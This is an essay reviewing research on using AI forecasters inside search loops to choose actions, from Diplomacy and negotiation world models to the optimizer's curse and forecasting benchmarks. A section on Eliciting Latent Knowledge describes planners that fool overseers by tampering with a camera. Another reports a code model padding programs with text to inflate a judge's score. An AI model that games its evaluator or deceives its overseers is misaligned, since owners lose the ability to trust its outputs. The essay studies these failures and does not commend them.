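*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which plays the full game, including private negotiations. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero sent 5,277 messages, and its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

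Cicero is much more than a forecaster with a loop. One of its models does predict human moves, from the board and the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained:

- a function that estimates how good a position is, and a strategy for playing, both by having the program play against itself with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour
- a language model that writes messages to fit a given plan, using 12.9 million messages from human games
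- a model that infers the plan behind a message, from conversations that looked truthful
- 16 classifiers that reject nonsensical messages, along with filters for messages that contradict the plan or give too much away

Neither imitation nor self-play was enough on its own in Diplomacy. A pure imitator may learn misleading correlations between what people say and what they do. A program that learned only by playing itself was superhuman in the two-player version of the game, but did badly in games with several humans because it didn't follow their norms.

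Cicero's planning method therefore combines the two. It assumes that each player maximises u − λD, where u is the player's expected score and D measures how far the player's choices are from what the imitator predicts. The larger λ is, the more players are assumed to follow habit rather than pursue their interests. Cicero then chooses a nearly optimal reply to these predictions. This worked very well, but Cicero has so many trained parts that we can't tell from the final score how much a predictor of human moves and a short program would have achieved without the rest.

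### Language models as predictors of other people

Results are worse when a language model has to replace both the rules and the specialised forecaster. Ni and colleagues had a program play ten phases of Diplomacy in which a language model predicted each new board from the program's own orders. They then replayed the same orders in the real game. A game counted as a success if the program ended with at least as many supply centres as it started with. With GPT-6-Sol, a large commercial model, the program succeeded in 83.6% of the predicted games and 39.8% of the real replays. The same program succeeded in 65% of games when it was given the real board before every move.

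Some of the drop comes from carrying out old orders on a board that has changed. But the program wasn't searching for the plans that looked best, so search can't explain why the imagined games went so well. The model seems to have generated opponents who were too easy to beat. Ni and colleagues also tested a smaller model trained on Diplomacy. When they gave it the other players' orders, its imagined and real success rates were much closer, at 55.6% and 50.6%.

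They also tested search directly. The program proposed up to ten sets of orders, a language model trained extensively on the game predicted the board after each, and the program played the best set. Search helped almost as much as checking the candidates with the real rules when the model was given the other players' upcoming moves, but hardly at all when it wasn't.

Two differences probably explain why this result appears to contradict Gray and colleagues' results. First, the language models are poor at predicting the other players' orders. Without training on the game, GPT-6-Sol predicted 20.7% of them correctly, less than the 22.6% achieved by always naming each unit's most frequent order. DipNet predicted 45.9% correctly. Second, SearchBot considers many possible replies, while the language models in this study predict a single next board. When many units interact, even DipNet almost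 never predicts the whole board correctly, so a program that relies on one prediction will usually rely on a wrong one.

*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second point can matter. A seller can ask for $90, which the buyer has a 60% chance of accepting, or $80, which the buyer has a 90% chance of accepting. A model that predicts only the most likely response predicts a sale at either price, so a seller who relies on it asks for $90. But the expected revenue is higher at $80 (0.9 × $80 = $72) than at $90 (0.6 × $90 = $54).

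Researchers trained a small language model to list several possible responses to each candidate action, with a probability and expected results for each response. In simulated negotiations with restaurants and building contractors, customers using this model reached an average utility of 261. The average was 206 with a similarly trained model that predicted only one response, and 195 when the customer chose among candidate actions without predictions. Further training raised the 261 to 273. The final version had the best average on 13 of 15 measures across five simulated social settings.

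Predicting even one response can help. In *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one language model proposed something to say, a second predicted how the conversation would change, and the first then revised its proposal. On a set of difficult role-played social situations, this improved the performance of most combinations of models, by up to 18%, though some stayed the same or got worse. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than Llama 4 at pursuing goals in conversation, scoring 6.04 out of 10 against 4.52, but their predictions were about equally useful to the agents that received them. A model can therefore provide useful forecasts for a search even if it is mediocre at pursuing goals in conversation itself.

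In both studies, the other parties were language models too, and people may be harder to predict. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls social simulation premature, partly because language models do much worse at reasoning about what one person thinks a second believes a third thinks. Its evidence for this is from 2023, so current models may well be better.

Pham and colleagues' training data would also be difficult to get outside a simulation. They saved the state of a conversation, took the same action from it 50 times, and recorded how the other parties responded. This produces interventional forecasts. But the model's forecasts of final results still assume that the negotiator will continue without the model's help after the current move, just as the forecaster in the card game assumes that a random player will choose the next two cards.

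## How accurate forecasts must be before search helps

An adviser can know a great deal about bills and still be no help in choosing what to do about one. Suppose each action open to the water group raises or lowers the bill's chances by 3 points. One adviser knows exactly how likely the bill is to pass if nobody intervenes, but assumes that actions have no effect. She answers 40% for all five options, so her forecasts can't rank them. Each of her forecasts about an action is 3 points off, which adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to her expected Brier score. A second adviser adds 20 points to the true chance every time. This adds 0.2² = 0.04 to his expected score, about 44 times as much, but he ranks the options perfectly.

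Her mistake worsens her score by only about a twentieth of the 0.017 gap that the Forecasting Research Institute once reported between the best AI system and superforecasters. When the true chance is near 50%, luck typically moves the difference between her score on a question and a perfect forecaster's by about 0.03. An evaluator would therefore need more than 4,000 resolved questions to be reasonably sure that she was doing worse. Questions that don't name an action would not reveal the mistake, however many she answered.

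### The optimizer's curse

Whether a search loop can use a forecaster depends on how large the forecaster's errors are compared with the differences between actions. Suppose the true effects of the candidate actions, in percentage points, follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. Suppose also that each forecast's error follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of t, and that the errors are independent of the effects and of each other. Errors that all the forecasts share, like the second adviser's 20 points, don't count towards t.

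The loop takes the candidate with the highest forecast out of N, and its expected gain follows in four steps:

1. The forecast effects vary more than the true ones, because the errors add to the variation. Their standard deviation is √(s² + t²).
2. The highest of N forecasts is therefore m · √(s² + t²) on average, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. This is the gain that the forecasts promise.
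3. True effects account for only a share s²/(s² + t²) of the variation. An action with a forecast effect of x therefore has an average true effect of x · s²/(s² + t²).
4. Multiplying the promised gain by this share gives the real gain, m · s²/√(s² + t²).

The table gives the real gain in percentage points for s = 2, with the promised gain in brackets.

| Candidates | No errors | t = 1 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
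| 10 | 3.1 (3.1) | 2.8 (3.4) | 1.0 (9.7) |
| 100 | 5.0 (5.0) | 4.5 (5.6) | 1.6 (15.9) |
| 1,000 | 6.5 (6.5) | 5.8 (7.2) | 2.0 (20.5) |

With t = 6, the loop's choice from 100 candidates adds only 1.6 points, although it looks like a large gain. This forecaster would need more than 80,000 candidates to match what the better one achieves with ten.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the gap between the promised and the real result in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The forecasts in the table are unbiased, since each is as likely to be too high as too low. But the action with the highest forecast is usually both good and overrated, so whoever chooses it should expect to be disappointed. Their 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error, reports a larger effect than the original article. If three equally good options have estimates with a standard error of 1, the chosen one looks 0.85 better than it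 is, on average. If the options are really one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original article had 0.22), and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

Search still achieves 71% of the gain a perfect forecaster would give when forecast errors are as large as the effects (t = s), and 32% when they are three times as large, as with t = 6 here. So the fourth premise doesn't require great precision, but the errors can't be much larger than the effects, which are often small in politics.

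The Brier score can rank forecasters in the wrong order for use in search. Errors with t = 6 add 0.0036 to a forecaster's score. A forecaster who predicts that no action has any effect scores better, because her errors add only s², or 0.0004. But a search loop gains nothing from her forecasts, while it gains 1.6 points from those with the larger errors.

All these figures assume that the average candidate action has no effect. If it instead lowers the bill's chances by 2 points, which seems quite possible for a list of untested political ideas, every gain in the table falls by 2 points. With t = 6 and 100 candidates, the loop then predicts a gain of 13.9 points, but the actual gain is −0.4, which is worse than doing nothing.

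A forecaster who allowed for his own errors would shrink each forecast effect towards the average. He would then forecast 1.6 points for the best action, which is what it would deliver, so the group wouldn't be disappointed. This would help the group decide whether the action is worth taking, but it wouldn't make the action any better.

### When more search does harm

In the table, a longer list always helps, if only a little. Errors that follow a bell curve are rarely enormous, so even a very high forecast partly reflects how good the action is. Other kinds of error can make a longer list worse than a short one.

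Suppose a forecaster predicts the effects of 99% of actions exactly. For the other 1%, it misreads the question and predicts a random effect between +20 and +60 points. True effects still have a standard deviation of 2, so if the list contains even one of these blunders, the search will almost always choose an action whose effect was misjudged. With 10 candidates, the list probably contains no blunder, and the loop gains 2.8 points on average. With 25, it gains 3.1. With 100, there is a 63% chance of at least one blunder and the average gain falls to 1.8. With 1,000, the gain is nearly zero. Yet the blunders add only about 0.0017 to the forecaster's average Brier score. Such errors are called heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme misses are much more common than under a bell curve.

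Actions unlike anything in the training data cause a similar problem. The data presumably includes many reports and committee hearings, but few campaigns that deliver a truckload of brown water to the capitol. Suppose the group has 90 ordinary ideas, for which t = 1, and adds ten strange ones, for which t = 6. The strange ideas are no better or worse on average, but their forecasts vary much more, so one of them has the highest forecast 87% of the time. The expected real gain falls from 4.4 points to 1.5. Adding strange ideas can therefore make a search loop worse unless the forecaster is reliable about them.

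More accurate forecasts would solve both of these problems, but not the one in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). This report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond with a camera and a large array of machinery. A predictor takes in the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and a program searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

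Some actions put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The predicted video then shows a safe diamond, and the prediction is correct, because that is what the camera will show. Even a perfect predictor doesn't help, because the loop judges plans by how the video looks, not by whether the diamond is safe. Searching more plans raises the chance of finding one that produces a misleading video. If one plan in a thousand does this and those plans always produce the best-looking video, a search over ten plans has about a 1% chance of including one, and a search over 5,000 has about a 99% chance.

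Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict the video. They consider training a second output, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can check its answers only in simple cases, where an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that states what a person watching the video would believe. Success in training therefore doesn't show which kind of reporter it produced. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but the system would still search for plans to fool its owners. A later note, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still addresses how to distinguish a diamond that stays from one that only appears to.

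The vault thought experiment depends on plans too complicated for people to follow. The water group would notice if its loop recommended paying a pollster to report high support. But a milder version of the problem can arise from a simple plan. A loop that maximises the chance that "the clean-water bill passes" may recommend amendments until the bill has no effect on water. The forecast would be right, and the group would get the outcome it specified.

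### Judges in tree search

Experiments with language models have put a rough number on the accuracy that search requires. In 2024, Chen, White and colleagues, in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, had one model, CodeLlama-13B, propose programs and another judge whether each program was correct. They compared three ways of using the judge:

- Re-ranking: sample five complete programs and return the one with the highest score.
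- Iterative correction: have the proposing model revise the best program so far, for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search: build the program a step at a time, extending whichever partial program has the highest score.

The tasks were turning questions from two collections, Spider and Bird, into database queries and writing short programs to solve school mathematics problems. The judge was first simulated so that its accuracy could be controlled. It gave the right score with a chosen probability and the opposite score otherwise. Tree search did consistently worse than the other methods when the judge was 80% accurate or less. It began to beat them at about 90%, but took at least 10–20 times as long.

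They then tried real judges. On Spider, without search, the proposing model's most likely answer was right 62.3% of the time. The table gives the judge's accuracy at picking the correct program from a pair and the success rate with each method.

| Judge on Spider | Pairs judged correctly | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained to judge queries | 69.7% | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| The same kind of model, shown what each query returns | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
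| A perfect judge | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Tree search did worse than no search with the weakest of these judges, and it clearly beat re-ranking only with the perfect judge.

Tree search needs a more accurate judge because it relies on the judge repeatedly. Once a wrong partial program gets a high score, the search keeps extending it and rarely returns to the alternatives. Iterative correction has a similar weakness. In 37 of the Spider problems, re-ranking found the right answer and iterative correction didn't. In 15 of those, iterative correction had found the right query but replaced it with a wrong one that the judge scored higher.

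Something like the vault example happened in practice, on a small scale, with the mathematics problems. When Chen and colleagues asked CodeLlama-13B to fix its programs, it often added explanations in ordinary English. These stopped the programs from running, but they shared words with the problem, which raised the score the judge gave. Iterative correction, with the same model as judge, solved 10.2% of the problems, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt. Adding a check that each program ran raised the result for iterative correction to 42.2%.

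The 90% figure gives a rough idea of how accurate a forecaster would need to be. In the bell-curve model, a forecaster with t = 6 and s = 2 puts two random actions in the right order 60% of the time, and one with t = 1 does so 85% of the time. To reach 90%, the errors (t) would have to be about a third as large as the effects (s), or 0.65 points. This comparison is loose because campaigns differ by degree, while a query is either right or wrong.

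The models in that study are now very old, and the threshold came from one proposing model and a few tasks. Even then, GPT-4-Turbo picked the correct program from a pair 93.8% of the time on the mathematics problems, though only about 76% of the time on the database questions. Chen and colleagues considered it too expensive to use in the searches. Search still seems to depend on a good judge. The survey by Wei and colleagues reports only marginal gains from tree search on tasks without a reliable check. It also describes searches over retrieved documents, where a check can confirm only part of an answer, as fragile when the scores are noisy.

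### Plausible futures that ignore the action

A later robot experiment isolates the forecaster better because it keeps the rest of the loop the same. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated table with four cubes and three printed pictures. Each instruction describes a cube and a picture to put it on, which gives 12 possible tasks per table. The robot chooses from 12 candidate motions, one for each task, so the right motion is always available. One model predicts what would happen after each motion, and a second model, trained to match videos with text, scores how well each prediction fits the instruction.

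| Source of the predicted future | Success on 288 new tasks |
|---|---|
| The real future, from running each motion | 93% |
| Li and colleagues' predictor | 87% |
| DreamDojo, a model that generates video | 17% |
| No prediction, only the planned movement of the arm | 9% |
| Random choice | 8.3% |

Li and colleagues trained DreamDojo on the same demonstrations as their own predictor. Its videos looked plausible but didn't follow the commanded motions, so the 12 candidates received nearly the same scores. Someone rating the videos for realism might have thought DreamDojo an excellent predictor. Its problem is much like that of the adviser who knew how often bills pass but gave actions no effect.

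The winning method's developers ran the comparison, and others might have got better results from DreamDojo. The comparison also concerns robot arms, and a text forecaster may fail in different ways. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that success can depend almost entirely on how accurately a model predicts the effects of actions. Scoring also mattered. When Li and colleagues supplied the real futures but used a smaller scoring model from the same family, success fell from 93% to 33%.

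### Forecasts that don't fit together

Nobody can observe t directly for language models that forecast events, because the true chances are unknown. But some errors can be detected without knowing the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for forecasts that contradict each other. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock would fall slightly the next day, a 38.33% chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader who bet at these odds on the two separate events and against the combined one would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

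Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit. They prove that this profit equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any single forecast. True probabilities are always coherent, so at least one forecast must be wrong by at least that amount, which is 1.1 percentage points in the example. This gives a minimum value for e, the largest forecast error, which is used in the 2e bound on the loss from search.

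Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 possible results for a stock's next day, each in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. The average floor ranged from 0.2 points for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their coherence and only 32 by their Brier scores.

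Irrelevant details in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent. Examples included the user having drunk coffee that morning, the user's phone battery being at 70%, optimism about the stock, and a gut feeling of 70% from somebody who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. Some of these details raised incoherence about tenfold, which would put the floor at around 2 points, as large as the true effects in the table with the search results. Relevant information, such as a news headline about the company, could also increase incoherence.

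This is worrying for a search loop, because queries about different actions must use different words. A query about attack advertisements has an angrier tone than one about a report on lead pipes. If tone moves the forecast by a point or two, the loop will choose actions partly by the tone of their queries. The study doesn't test this, because its queries are about stock returns and don't name actions. Its experiments with irrelevant details also use a single model from August 2025.

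Coherence checks also miss an error that matters for planning. A forecaster could pass every check and still rank the actions backwards, because forecasts for different actions have almost no logical connection. For example, a 47% chance with the amendment and a 44% chance with testimony are consistent with each other, and they would still be consistent if the figures were swapped.

### What the remedies cost

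One remedy is to average several forecasters. If four have independent errors with t = 6, their average has t = 3, and the expected gain from 100 candidates rises from 1.6 to 2.8 points. This takes 400 forecasts instead of 100, but using a single forecaster on 400 candidates would give only 1.9 points. With t = 1, the longer list is better, giving 5.3 points against 4.9 from averaging. So extra forecasts should go toward averaging when the forecaster is poor and toward more candidates when it is good.

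Averaging can't remove errors that the forecasters share. If half the variance of each error is common to all of them, even a thousand forecasters with t = 6 would get the group only 2.1 points. Models trained on much the same text probably share many errors, including those from confounding. Averaging repeated answers from one model helps even less. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across all five attempts, so averaging them improved coherence only modestly.

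GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it gave all 14 forecasts in response to a single query. The water group could likewise put its five options in one query, which requires no extra work and at least asks about them all in the same wording. But a single query can't hold thousands of candidates, and coherent answers may still be wrong.

Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty by multiplying each forecast effect by s²/(s² + t²), with a larger t for actions that the forecaster knows less about. If every action has the same t, this changes the predicted gain but not the choice. With the 90 ordinary and ten strange ideas, it changes the choice too. An ordinary idea forecast at +5.5 counts as 4.4, a strange one forecast at +9.7 counts as about 1, and the expected real gain returns to 4.4 points. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on the idea's history, notes that Smith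 and Winkler and a similar article a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method uses the options themselves to estimate how much true effects vary, then moves each forecast towards the average accordingly.

The group will also reject good strange ideas. One that really adds 8 points will typically get a forecast of about +8, count as 0.8 and rank below a mediocre press release. Someone also has to estimate t for each action, which is hardest for unfamiliar ones. Disagreement between forecasters is an easy substitute, but it doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

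A group that mainly wants a realistic estimate of an action's value can choose the action with one set of forecasts and then value it with a fresh set. This is the idea behind cross-fitting, one of the methods that *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares. Cross-fitting performed best when the options were similar, which is also when the optimizer's curse is most severe. The second set of forecasts doesn't improve the choice unless the group is prepared to drop the chosen action if its estimated value falls sharply.

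Limiting the search is the only remedy here that saves queries. In the example with 1% blunders, stopping at 25 candidates gains 3.1 points, while continuing to 1,000 gains none. But nobody would know in advance that 25 was the right number, and 25 candidates will usually not include a plan that only one draw in a thousand produces.

A variant called quantilization keeps the long list but picks at random from the top tenth. With 1,000 candidates, of which 1% are blunders, the top 100 would contain about ten blunders and 90 good actions, and a random pick would gain 3.2 points on average. If the forecaster made no errors, a random pick from the top tenth would gain 3.5 points, compared with 6.5 for picking the top-ranked action.

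## What tests of forecasting and planning show

In the bell-curve model, a good event forecaster can be useless to a search loop. The most informative evidence on how often this happens in practice comes from tests that give the same forecasters at least two of three tasks: forecasting events, forecasting the effects of an action, and choosing an action.

### Forecasts for an altered game

Only one history happens, so real events can't show whether a forecast for an untried action was right. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, collect gold and fight each other. A language model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen later, such as whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer then plays the rest of the game, and each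 forecast gets a Brier score.

To test P(Y | do(X)), Lee and colleagues copy a saved game, change one thing in the copy and play on from there. One pilot changed a civilisation's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. They make the change regardless of the state of the game, so it can't be a sign of a hidden advantage, as a meeting with the committee chair was.

They then scored two forecasts from each model against the altered game, one made before the model knew of the change and one that took it into account. All nine models they compared did better when they knew of the change, with Brier scores improving by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Part of the improvement may come from simple arithmetic. In a sample report, the three richest civilisations have between 261 and 455 gold, so a model that just adds 500 to its treasury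 forecast will do much better than one that doesn't.

These gains are compatible with bad scores because, as the appendix explains, a gain compares two forecasts of the altered game. When Claude Opus 4.5 knew about the switch to a republic, its Brier score was 0.360, far worse than the 0.169 it got with no condition in the question or the 0.165 it got with a placebo condition that changed nothing. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 10% chance of having 20 cities by turn 90. In the original game it doesn't get there, and the forecast scores 0.01. In the altered game it does, so the same forecast would score 0.81. Revising the forecast to 40% improves that score to 0.36, a large gain, but the result is still much worse than 0.01.

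This is only a likely explanation, because Lee and colleagues don't say which game the 0.169 is from. Opus 4.5 also isn't one of the nine models with positive gains, so knowing about the republic may really have made its forecasts worse. Either way, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. A model can therefore react to an intervention and still forecast the results badly.

Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43, across 30 models, between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's questions about real statistics. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.) The correlation is 0.63 for game questions about 30 turns ahead and 0.17 for those about 150 turns ahead, though the lower figure could easily be chance. These results suggest that skill at forecasting real events carries over to events in a game, but they all concern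 forecasts of P(Y), with no intervention. The researchers don't report whether the better event forecasters also gained more from knowing about the interventions, and no model in the study chose an action.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) extends this kind of test by having language models advise an agent playing in a similar simulated world. Two of the advisers, Opus and Sol, were worse than a third, Kimi, at forecasting which things tend to occur together, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. But they were the best at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect, and their advice seems to have improved the agent's decisions more than Kimi's did. In one game, the agent had misread a conditional chance of losing cities as a certainty. Opus corrected this and had it spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities.

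This is what we would expect if accurately predicting the effects of actions matters more than skill at forecasting events. But the advisers also suggested plans, which gave the agent more options, so some of their value came from those suggestions.

### Managing a call centre

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tests how well ten language models manage simulated bank call centres. The simulator draws on a real bank's records of when people called, how long the calls took and when callers hung up. For each of 14 fictional banks, a model read 26 weeks of management reports and chose a plan, such as moving staff to the evening or introducing an AI voice agent. In a new conversation, it then forecast the effects of a list of changes that was the same for every model. The simulator can replay the same calls under any plan, so Siddiqui and Perera could measure the actual effect of each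 plan and change.

They measured decision value as the saving compared with changing nothing, as a percentage of the total cost. A forecast score of 0% means the forecasts were as good as predicting that no change has any effect, and 100% means they were perfect. The table shows the seven models for which they report both figures.

| Model | Decision value | Forecast improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 77% |
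| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.7% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.5% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 5.3% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 53% |

Siddiqui and Perera stress that planning and forecasting skill don't always coincide. Luna, for example, forecast effects better than Qwen3.8 Flash, but its plans had almost no value. Overall, though, the models rank very similarly on the two skills. Siddiqui and Perera don't give a correlation, but their figures for the nine models they ranked imply one of at least 0.9. This correlation is less certain than it looks, because the seven best planners are too close together for their order to be reliable. The models also differ in general ability, which probably helps with both tasks.

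Luna seems to have failed because of its proposals. Its plans contained five staffing changes on average, compared with 46 in Astra's. In 43% of Luna's runs, the plan cost more than doing nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash left operations unchanged in 75% of its runs, mostly at banks where some change would have lowered costs.

A second comparison also points to the importance of proposals, since a good idea of which plans to consider apparently helped more than accurate forecasts of many plans. For every bank, a conventional search program tried 540 plans in the simulator and kept the best. This was in effect a search loop with a nearly perfect forecaster, because the simulator also determined the results. Astra could not query the simulator freely and could only buy short, noisy trials, but it still found a better plan in half of its runs.

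On average, every model correctly predicted the direction of each effect, including some that aren't obvious. For example, coaching staff makes more callers hang up, because staff who are being coached aren't answering the phone. But all the models overstated the size of the same three effects:

- AI assistance shortened calls by 8.6 seconds, and the models predicted 9.0 to 12.6.
- Offering to call people back cut the average wait by 0.2 seconds, and the models predicted 1.1 to 5.4.
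- A voice agent raised the share of repeat calls by 0.10 percentage points, and the models predicted 0.46 to 0.58.

The models overstate the effect of AI assistance by a factor of at most 1.5 and the effect of callbacks by a factor of at least 5.5, so a search loop set to maximize customer satisfaction would spend too much on callbacks. If the factor were the same for every effect, the loop would still rank the options correctly. Siddiqui and Perera suspect that exaggerated sales material in the documents partly caused the errors, though they haven't tested this. Such material wouldn't easily explain the third error, since a vendor has no reason to exaggerate repeat calls.

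Siddiqui and Perera then tested whether the forecast ranking holds outside the simulator. Twelve models forecast the effects of 33 real changes, about half of them at software teams that had started using AI coding tools. The ranking on these changes correlated at 0.92 with the ranking in the simulator. The correlation could be as low as 0.50 given random variation in which changes were included, and it is 0.73 without the two changes at one American bank. They disguised the cases and checked whether the models recognised them. In an early check, at least one model identified the source of 37 of the 38 original candidates. They disguised 23 of the final 33 more heavily, and didn't score a model on any case whose outcome it seemed to know already. Some of the agreement between the rankings may come from how well the models judged their own uncertainty, which affects both scores.

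Only six of the 33 changes come from randomised trials. Forecasts for the other 27 are scored against the difference between the months before and after the change. A call centre that brings in a new system because complaints are rising may see further increases that the system didn't cause. Most of this check therefore tests forecasts of what tends to follow a change, and is weaker evidence about what the change causes. Siddiqui works for a company, Afterflow, that may profit from interest in such tests. The simulator and scoring code are private, so others can't repeat the work.

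### From accurate forecasts to good choices

The closest thing to a clean comparison uses forecasters that aren't language models. In *ACTTIME*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained eight programs to predict measurements in four simulated systems: a building's battery, a set of traffic lights, a greenhouse and a chain of warehouses. Each program learned from records of actions and what followed. All eight then received the same situations and lists of candidate plans, with the same rule for choosing among them, so only the forecaster differed. The simulator provided the true result of every plan.

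Zhou and colleagues ranked the programs on three tasks: predicting what happened, predicting how an alternative plan would change it, and ranking the candidate plans. In 17.8% of pairs of programs, the one that was better at predicting events was worse at predicting effects. In 28.4% of pairs, the one that was better at predicting effects was worse at ranking plans. If the skills were unrelated, each figure would be 50%.

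In their results, the program with the better average score for predicting events also had the better average score for choosing plans in 91 of 112 comparisons. Much of this agreement comes from the large gap in accuracy between four strong programs and four weak ones. Among the four strong programs, which differed little in accuracy, the better predictor chose worse plans in 10 of 24 comparisons, which is close to chance.

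The reversal was most striking in the warehouses, where a simple linear method chose the best plans of all eight methods despite predicting events poorly. Its average prediction error was 0.221, nearly three times the 0.079 of ActTime, the program that Zhou and colleagues developed. On a planning scale where the best available plan scores 0 and a random choice scores 1, the linear method scored 0.117 and ActTime scored 0.156.

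All eight programs took the planned actions as input, so they met the first premise. When Zhou and colleagues removed that input from ActTime, its errors in predicting events grew about fourfold and its losses from bad choices sixteenfold. The systems also have only a handful of controls each, and the programs trained on the same system they had to manage, an advantage that a general forecaster of elections and inflation rates lacks.

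An artificial experiment helps explain why a forecaster's total accuracy is a poor guide to planning success. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested one fixed planner in a small grid world with 48 versions of its forecaster, which had different amounts of noise in quantities both relevant and irrelevant to the decision. When the relevant noise was held constant, the planner's success hardly changed, even though the forecaster's total error varied by a factor of 14 or more. Relevant noise did no harm until it reached about one grid square, when success collapsed.

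Search can also take a forecaster outside the range of its experience. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 37,665 tasks based on simulators of data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. Each task gives a history of how some quantity responded to several changes in certain settings, and the forecaster predicts the response to one more change. In "replay" tasks, the new change repeats an earlier one, and in "novel" tasks it goes beyond any value in the history. The score is the reduction in error compared with assuming that nothing changes.

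| Forecaster | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL, a model for numerical data | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

TS-ICL does almost as well as the language models on familiar changes but less than half as well as Opus 4.8 on novel ones. Opus 4.8's score on novel changes fell from 75% when one setting changed to 19% when five did. Seeing more past changes raised its score from 24% to 58%.

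This is awkward for search because a plan usually changes several things at once, and the most promising candidates are often the most extreme. Ashok and colleagues also made the task easier than most real ones, because each setting always pushes the outcome in one direction. They didn't have anyone choose among the changes, so the test doesn't measure how much worse a planner would do because of the errors.

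### Policies that somebody has already tried

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) reports a test closer to the water group's problem. Four language models answered questions about 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had already measured. The measurements come from randomised trials or from methods designed to separate cause from coincidence, so the correct answers are interventional. The models were right 98.7% of the time when they only had to accept or reject a proposed answer. When they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

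That average combines very different results. GPT-5.2 got 94.3% of the harder questions right, Claude Opus 4.6 61.7% and GPT-4.1 51.7%. Accuracy varied even more with the wording of the prompt. It was 93.1% when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step, but 34.2%, about as bad as guessing, when it mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. A search loop that includes a lobbyist's opinion in each query could therefore lose most of the forecaster's advantage over guessing.

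One of the hardest cases was a well-known study of daycare centres that started fining parents who collected their children late. The fines made more parents come late, and the models answered correctly only 39% of the time. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy across both types of question only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models made the same mistakes each time.

The test uses studies chosen because they are prominent enough to be in the models' training data, so it doesn't show how well the models would predict the effects of a new policy. Accuracy wasn't higher for studies that other researchers cite more often, which is some evidence that the models weren't relying only on memory. In any case, the water group needs to know more than the direction of each effect, because testimony and the farm amendment both help its bill and it has to know which helps more.

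### Betting on forecasts

Skill at forecasting events should lead most directly to good choices in betting, because a small bet hardly affects the event. But a trader with good forecasts can still lose money, because profit comes only from the difference between the event's true probability and the market price.

A forecaster who repeats the market price will usually have an excellent Brier score but will never find a bet worth making. Suppose another forecaster is typically off by 6 points, market prices are typically off by 2 points, and the errors are independent. By the same formula used for the optimizer's curse, when the forecast is 10 points above the price, the contract is underpriced by 10 × 2²/(2² + 6²) = 1 point on average. With a fee of two cents per dollar of payout, buying the contract loses money on average.

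In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), language models forecast 1,367 events from prediction markets, and every model received the same news and prices. Yang and colleagues call the models' market returns promising. In *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues say that the best models in the same project matched the market's accuracy but didn't break even. Both descriptions could be fair, since matching the market's accuracy is impressive but doesn't earn money.

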